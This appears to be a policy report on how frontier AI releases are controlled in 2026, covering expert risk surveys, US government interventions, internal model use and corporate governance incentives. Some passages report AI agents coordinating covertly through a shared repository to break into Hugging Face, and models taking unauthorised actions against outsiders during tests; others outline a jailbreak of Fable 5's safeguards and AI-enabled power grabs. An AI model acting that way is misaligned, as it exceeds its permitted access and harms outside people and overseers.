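The need for revenue also makes it harder to keep a decisive lead. A company must sell good models to pay for its chips, and use many of those chips to serve customers instead of improving its AI. It also relies on other businesses to adapt the models to particular kinds of work, so some of the profit and influence goes to them. A company that used its best AI only for research might improve it faster, but it would have to persuade investors to wait longer for a return.

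These limits would be weaker for Google, which makes large profits and has its own chips, though it relies on outside factories to make them. They would also weaken for any company whose AI could earn enough money or run enough businesses to replace its partners. And partners will restrain a company only if they want to. A government could instead decide to share the company's power, and together they would be far more dangerous than the company alone.

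A few insiders could also misuse AI to seize power in their own country, which would be easier than dominating the world. Tom Davidson and colleagues examined this danger in 2025. Seizing power normally requires many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a president, a general or a company's executives might need very few people. Competition between countries offers little protection, because a foreign rival with equally good AI would not necessarily stop a coup.

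### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about these and other dangers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three.

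The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally serious damage to democracy or rights.

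| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought precautions would reduce the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two fifths. One participant said this was because the organisations building AI are also the best placed to profit from it, so their power grows in a way that technical safeguards cannot easily reverse. When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

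These figures do not give the probability of a decisive strategic advantage, because the survey defined power centralisation broadly enough to include a few companies growing rich while inequality increased. The participants were specialists in AI risk, 79% of them from Europe or North America, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The survey is better evidence that experts rank concentrated power among the most serious risks than that concentrated power has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe.

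### Keeping rivals within reach of the leader

Hadshar and Davidson consider a decisive lead a serious danger, but they think governments could make it very unlikely. In an appendix to their Forethought note, they suggest three measures:

- Outsiders would oversee how the leading project trained and used its AI, to prevent it from gaining influence illegitimately.
- The leader would have to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best, so it could not keep their abilities to itself or charge monopoly prices.
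- It would have to sell other AGI projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

The third measure would adapt automatically if progress sped up. Suppose that each year algorithms improve sixfold and developers triple the computing power of their training runs. Effective compute then grows 18-fold a year, and a tenfold lead takes almost ten months to build. If progress were four times as fast, the same lead would take less than two and a half months, so the leader would have to sell much newer models. At that pace, a rule that let the leader keep its models private for ten months would allow a far larger lead.

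Selling weights has drawbacks, however. Thieves would have more places to steal them from, and the leader would have less time to pause for safety work before others caught up. Nobody knows how effective compute translates into power, so a tenfold lead might be decisive. If American companies sold weights only to each other, the rule would keep any one of them from dominating the rest but would not stop the United States from dominating other countries.

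Governments would have to introduce these measures early, while they could still make the leader obey. Oversight is probably the best place to start, because it would not spread dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would examine how the largest companies use AI internally, but the bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, which would not cover a company quietly building an unbeatable lead.

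## Who decides when a powerful model is released

A government can restrain a leading developer only if it can stop the developer from using or selling a model. Congress has never given American officials a power designed for that purpose. In 2026 they relied on procurement law, export controls and informal requests, and companies made the other decisions themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Authority |
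|---|---|---|---|
| February and March | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The Defense Secretary | Two procurement laws |
| April | Only selected organisations get Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | A seller's right to choose its customers |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Export controls |
| 12 June | Everyone else loses access too | Anthropic | Its own choice, in order to obey the export controls |
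| Late June | GPT-5.6 goes first to customers the government approves | OpenAI, at the government's request | No order reported |
| September | Only trusted testers get Astra's strongest hacking abilities | OpenAI | A seller's right to choose its customers |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first dispute was over how a customer could use a model Anthropic already sold. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed in February, President Trump banned Anthropic from government work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a "supply-chain risk". The law firm Willkie (2026) says neither directive cited a law.

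The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in letters dated 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such label for an American company. Hegseth used two procurement laws, identified in Anthropic's court brief (2026) as 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic challenged the two labels in different courts, which disagreed.

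In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first label on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

In April, appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the second label, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). They upheld it two to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic is considering an appeal to the full court.

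Under the majority's reasoning, any developer that limits military use of its models risks the same label. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the ruling covers only military purchases. The Pentagon could not change Claude or stop Anthropic from selling it to others, and Lin blocked a broader order that would have barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

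### Early limits and government tests

Anthropic itself limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, Anthropic later said, so the company gave it to organisations that maintain critical infrastructure to let them repair their systems first. No federal law would have required Anthropic to ask permission to sell the model to everyone.

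On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give the government early access to more models. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

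Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. All five agreements are about testing and research. A worrying test result would give officials a reason to object to a release, but CAISI has no power to forbid it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up a more formal review and allows the government up to 30 days with a model before release. He had rejected a draft in May that would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

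Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the full text. The review has three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if so, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
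3. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait much longer. If only partners have the model for the next month, ordinary customers will get it about two months after the developer finishes it. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

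The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This protects developers less than it seems, because another clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

Lawyers doubted from the start that the review would stay optional. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but described its classified tests and review period as significant new mechanisms. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that the order could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. TechTarget questioned whether companies seeking government contracts could decline the review. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already shown how much a company could lose by refusing the government's terms.

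### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

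Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. On 12 June, officials called Anthropic and asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, a source close to the company told Fox Business.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

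Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. That decision was legally Anthropic's, but the Commerce Department left it little choice by making the ban effective at once.

The two sides described the danger very differently. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop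 new releases across the industry.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests of other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, since they could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defence, but the government has published none. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the department that issued the directive, agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extremely strong.

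A senior official gave Fox Business another reason for the controls, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The official said the company had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the problem. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. This second reason matters for other developers because they can prepare for a test of a model's capabilities, but can meet a standard of cooperation only by doing what officials ask.

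Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In Anthropic's view, the June directive met none of those conditions.

The two sides ended the dispute by negotiation. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse at coding and unwilling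 to answer basic biology questions.

Anthropic also made several promises that no law required:

- It would give the government early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Its own technical staff would work beside the government's testers.
- It would report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly.
- It would set aside computing power for government testing and research.

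The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the US lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The Commerce Department therefore used its power over exports to obtain something close to the "voluntary" review in the executive order.

The negotiations did not produce a public standard for future cases. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue over in June, but companies would have written it, and the government has no obligation to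 follow it.

### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

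The request came out of talks with the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science and technology office, which were worried about cyberattacks. Both offices coordinate policy and do not license products. OpenAI complied, then released the GPT-5.6 models more widely in July.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", although Stan describes a government request. The difference may have mattered little to OpenAI, because the government had just forced its main competitor's best models offline. The GPT-5.6 preview also went further than the executive order, which lets the government help choose early partners but does not mention approving individual customers.

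### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to present the review framework that the June order had called for. The companies accepted it, but the administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the framework's contents from accounts by people familiar with the talks and from other reports.

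The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, although one source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies then review it, with no single body responsible. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

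Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called this a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner (2026) also uses the term "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. The argument is that a company can be formally free to refuse a review and still be afraid to release a model without one. After June, every developer knew that the Commerce Department could cut off foreign users' access to a model within hours. A developer that submits its model for review at least learns of the government's objections before customers start using it.

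An ordinary licensing system would treat developers better in some ways, because a company would know which models needed a licence and what it had to prove, and could usually appeal a refusal. But selling a product without a required licence would itself be illegal, while skipping the 30-day review is not. The critics' description fits the GPT-5.6 preview well, because officials approved each customer. It is harder to tell whether it fits the framework itself, because outsiders do not know whether the reviewers have ever asked a company to delay or change a model.

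The wait also hurts the developer commercially. Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind the best closed one in early December, so a 30-day review could use up about a third of a lead that long. The developer would lose less of its lead if it would have spent the month testing the model anyway. Open-weight developers avoid the delay, but some told Nolan they could still lose business if customers came to prefer government-reviewed models.

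A coalition of 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump in a letter on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. They accept that officials may need to keep some parts secret, but argue that the government must still disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the review. They say that if only the largest companies know the rules, those companies could shape them to their own advantage, and that Congress needs to see the framework before it writes a law.

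Critics also disagree with the administration about which officials should be in charge. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency, rather than the national security agencies, to do the work in public. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the NSA led the group that developed the framework. The government has good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them. Those reasons do not justify keeping secret the rules on who must decide, by when, or how a company can object.

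Even CAISI's independence is now in doubt. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, whose new name included "Super Intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's tests are more useful if the people running them do not answer to whoever is negotiating with the companies.

### The White House accord

The companies continued to set their own limits. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that at first only trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Later that month OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests.

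On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House on how the companies would supervise themselves. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

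The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that breaks it faces no penalty. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a government task force adopted a charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force.

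The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
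| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls should monitor whether models behave as intended and keep them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This would address a real problem, since models from several of these companies had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. But a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The commitments also do not require a company to hold back a model if the auditor finds something wrong.

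### Legal powers in Europe and California

The European Union has a written power to remove a general-purpose AI model from the market, which the United States lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer and test the model itself. If the tests reveal a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it can fine developers that do not comply.

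California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when releasing it. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules, but no state official can use the law to block a release.

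| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US executive branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the strictest rules | Presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Those above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Duty before release | Assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a report by the time of release | None, though developers can volunteer for review |
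| Power to stop a model | The Commission can require withdrawal or recall | None | Commerce can restrict foreign access |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None for skipping the review or breaking the accord |

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. Europe's power is also more predictable than American export controls, because the developer can read the law in advance and challenge a decision in the EU's courts. But the Commission usually acts after a release. Like the American executive order, the Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and a recall cannot bring back the weights of an open model.

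The Commission can also act only on the European market. The United States was able to cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide because Anthropic is an American company and had to obey the Commerce Department. Washington therefore has more practical power over the leading closed models than any foreign regulator, even without a law written for the purpose. It has no similar power over a Chinese developer that posts its weights online.

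### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these rules start to apply when a developer offers a model to someone else. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. California's report is due when outsiders get the model, although the law also requires separate summaries of the risks from internal use. The 30-day period in the American order comes just before partners receive a model, when the developer's own staff may already have been using it for months.

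Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for AI research until May, and then submits it for a 30-day review. The reviewers might find a serious flaw and persuade the company not to sell the model. But by then the model could have written much of the code for its successor, and the flaw could have spread to the successor.

Nolan found one sign that the unpublished framework goes further. Developers must reportedly keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit their own employees' access during the 30-day review. These requirements would help only during the review, and only if the developer chose to submit the model. They might also discourage companies from submitting a model their researchers were relying on.

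The break-in at Hugging Face, the website that hosts AI models, shows that a model can do damage before anyone releases it. OpenAI's security researchers traced the incident back to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling to finish security tasks. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which became a kind of message board where they shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A rule about releases could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model.

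Government testing carries similar risks. In July Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. More government testing before release will therefore make outsiders safer only if the testers can contain the models they test.

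### The cryptography discoveries

Internal use can also produce dangerous knowledge. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing models it had not released, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and say that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

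Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published new attacks, found with Mythos Preview, on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so researchers could study the methods without putting anyone at risk. The December discoveries concern algorithms that people now rely on, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026). Publishing those methods could have helped criminals before anyone had time to replace the algorithms.

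Telling the government first was sensible, but it gave a few organisations an advantage over everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI know which algorithms to avoid and have brought their own move to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. A bank or hospital has to decide how urgently to act without knowing which of its systems are weak. Foreign governments depend on what Washington chooses to share. Britain, for example, learned the details from the United States.

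Two days before the joint statement, the White House and the companies discussed the discoveries in public and repeated the government's view that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". By then, the companies had decided whom to tell about the discoveries, and officials had helped decide how the public would hear about them. None of the release rules applied, because the danger came from what the models had discovered, not from people outside the companies using the models.

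### How to tell whether the state is in control

A disagreement over a finished model would show most clearly whether the state controls its release. If reviewers object and the company holds the model back without a formal order, the state has real control, whatever the executive order says about licensing. If the company releases the model anyway and faces no consequences, the review is only advice. Outsiders may never hear of such a disagreement while the framework stays secret. Even a yearly count of the models that officials reviewed, delayed or asked a company to change would help them judge how much influence the review has.

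The GPT-5.6 preview is the best evidence so far that control over releases has begun to pass to the government, because OpenAI let officials approve its customers even though no order to do so was reported. But it is only one case, from a month when the government had just shut down a competitor. The evidence would be stronger if officials also approved customers for later models from several companies, or if a company abandoned a launch date because a review had run past 30 days.

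Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend a developer's main products with little warning. A law such as the FRONTIER Act would clarify and limit that power, and a court ruling could do the same. Anthropic ended the June dispute by negotiating, which left open how far export law lets officials go when the same model serves Americans and foreigners. Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's labels, which suggests that judges could rule either way.

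The accord's first audits will show outsiders how much the companies still decide for themselves, unless the companies meet every deadline but publish nothing. If an auditor reports a serious problem and the company's board delays a model, self-regulation has had some effect. If the task force then insists on the delay, the accord is no longer purely voluntary.

If the government controlled only the sale of new models, companies would still decide when to use them for their own research, which may be the more important decision. To control that use, officials would need to know when it starts and be able to stop it. No law written for AI gives any American agency these powers. A government that gets them should have to give its reasons to a court or to Congress, because otherwise the decision would just move from a few people in the companies to a few people in the White House.

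## Why investors and boards accept risk

Companies still make most decisions about how to use their AI models, and they weigh a danger mainly by how much they themselves would lose. A simple theoretical model shows how far a company's judgment can differ from the public's, even when both agree on the facts.

Suppose a company is considering releasing an AI system that has a probability p of causing a disaster. Its owners gain G if all goes well and lose E in a disaster, so their expected return is (1 − p)G − pE, which is positive if p is below G/(G + E). Everyone else gains B if all goes well, perhaps through better medicine, and loses L in a disaster. For society, the release is worth the risk only if p is below (G + B)/(G + B + E + L).

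If G and E are both 1, B is 4 and L is 1,000, the owners would accept a risk of up to 50%, while society's limit would be 5/1,006, or about 0.5%. The public gets most of the benefits in this example, but it bears nearly all of the loss.

Society's limit depends heavily on the benefits. If AI would cure most diseases and B were also 1,000, society would accept a 50% risk too. Someone who expects benefits that large can favour a dangerous release without being selfish. But the formula compares releasing the system now with never releasing it. If two more years of testing would make the same system safer, releasing it today gives the public only two extra years of benefits, so society's limit is much lower.

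### Limited liability

Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but people harmed by the company can't claim the shareholders' homes or savings. This limited liability caps E. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before Anthropic's stock offering that the company expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic caused $10 trillion of damage, taking the whole company would cover at most 15% of it, and victims would probably recover much less because the shares would collapse.

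The ceiling distorts decisions most at companies with little to lose. Suppose a cautious release would certainly earn $1 billion, while a reckless one has a 90% chance of earning $2 billion and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts the company. A start-up worth $1 billion would choose the reckless release, because it would expect to make $1.7 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion would choose the cautious one, because it would expect to lose about $148 billion from the reckless release. High valuations can therefore make companies more careful, at least about disasters that investigators could trace to them.

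An individual investor has even less reason to consider the public's loss. Buying $10,000 of Anthropic shares hardly changes the chance of a disaster, so refusing to buy them makes the investor no safer.

### The rival who would build it anyway

Developers often argue that if they held back, a rival would build the same thing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival would, and that its system would be just as dangerous. Holding back then reduces the owners' expected loss by only a tenth, so the highest risk of disaster they would accept rises from 1/(1 + 1) to 1/(1 + 0.1), or from 50% to 91%. If they were sure that the rival would go ahead, they would accept any risk short of certain disaster.

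Society's limit stays at 0.5% because the public faces the same danger and gets the same benefits if the rival builds the system. Only the profit goes to someone else. The argument gives a company a reason to build the system before its rival does, but it does not make the system worth building.

The argument is stronger when the company is safer than its rival. If the rival's system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, society should prefer that the company go ahead as long as its own risk is below about 1.85%. A company with a 1.5% risk would qualify, even though that is three times society's usual limit. This holds only if the company's system replaces the rival's. If both are released, the combined risk rises from 2% to about 3.5%.

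Anthropic relies on a version of this argument. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company is willing to have outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

### Would developers be careful to save themselves?

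An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers too, so they already have a strong reason to be careful, and some are clearly worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

This objection shows that E is larger than the price of the shares, but E would have to be 200 times G to lower the owners' limit to 0.5%. A founder's own death is also a tiny part of a loss that falls on eight billion people. A mountaineer may accept a 5% chance of dying to reach a summit, but few people would let the mountaineer accept that risk for a whole city. Many disasters, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, would also spare the developers.

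Concern for other people reduces the risk more reliably than fear does. Suppose the owners count everyone else's gains and losses, but weigh them less than their own.

| Weight owners give to everyone else | Highest risk they accept |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

Even a 1% weight removes most of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to build some of this concern into their rules for choosing directors.

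### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge. From 2019, investors could buy into a for-profit subsidiary, but OpenAI capped their returns. The earliest investors could make at most 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity and could dismiss the chief executive.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors over the next four days. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

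The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers. Any board that wants to block a profitable release may face the same problem, particularly if employees own shares.

The crisis is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute over safety. An outside review found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. OpenAI said the review also concluded that the board did not dismiss him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Nobody knows whether the staff would have rebelled against directors who had clear evidence that a model was dangerous.

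In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and a foundation committee can halt a release. Microsoft held about 27% of the shares. After negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

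This gives the safety committee clearer power than the board had in 2023. But the foundation and the company began with nearly the same directors, so the foundation was hardly an independent check. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. In the model, raising G from 1 to 10 raises the owners' limit from 50% to 91%, but raises society's limit only from 0.5% to 1.4%.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

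Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company created a special class of stock that lets the trust elect directors, and this right grew as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. In the model, the trustees' G is close to zero, so they should have no reason to prefer the owners' limit to society's.

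*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has been able to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. For the stock offering in November, the company added a counterweight by giving its seven founders a single, jointly held share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this share brings them no profit. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

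Anthropic told investors that public shareholders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" they vote on. Ordinary shares together have 49.9% of the vote. The public would have a say only if most of the founders could not agree, because the founders' special share would then be voted in the same proportions as the ordinary shares. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

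The trust's majority is not fully secure, because one of its four seats is a "designated" seat. If the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq allows this because it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from its usual rule that the committee be independent.

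The trust is therefore sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. This is probably why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders cannot vote as employees, but the employees may side with them, as OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a similar dispute. They might use it to protect the mission if the trust neglects it, or to protect the value of their shares if the trust's caution threatens it.

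The trustees also have limited expertise in the most important decision, whether to deploy powerful AI. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Narasimhan does come from an industry in which companies routinely abandon products after bad test results.

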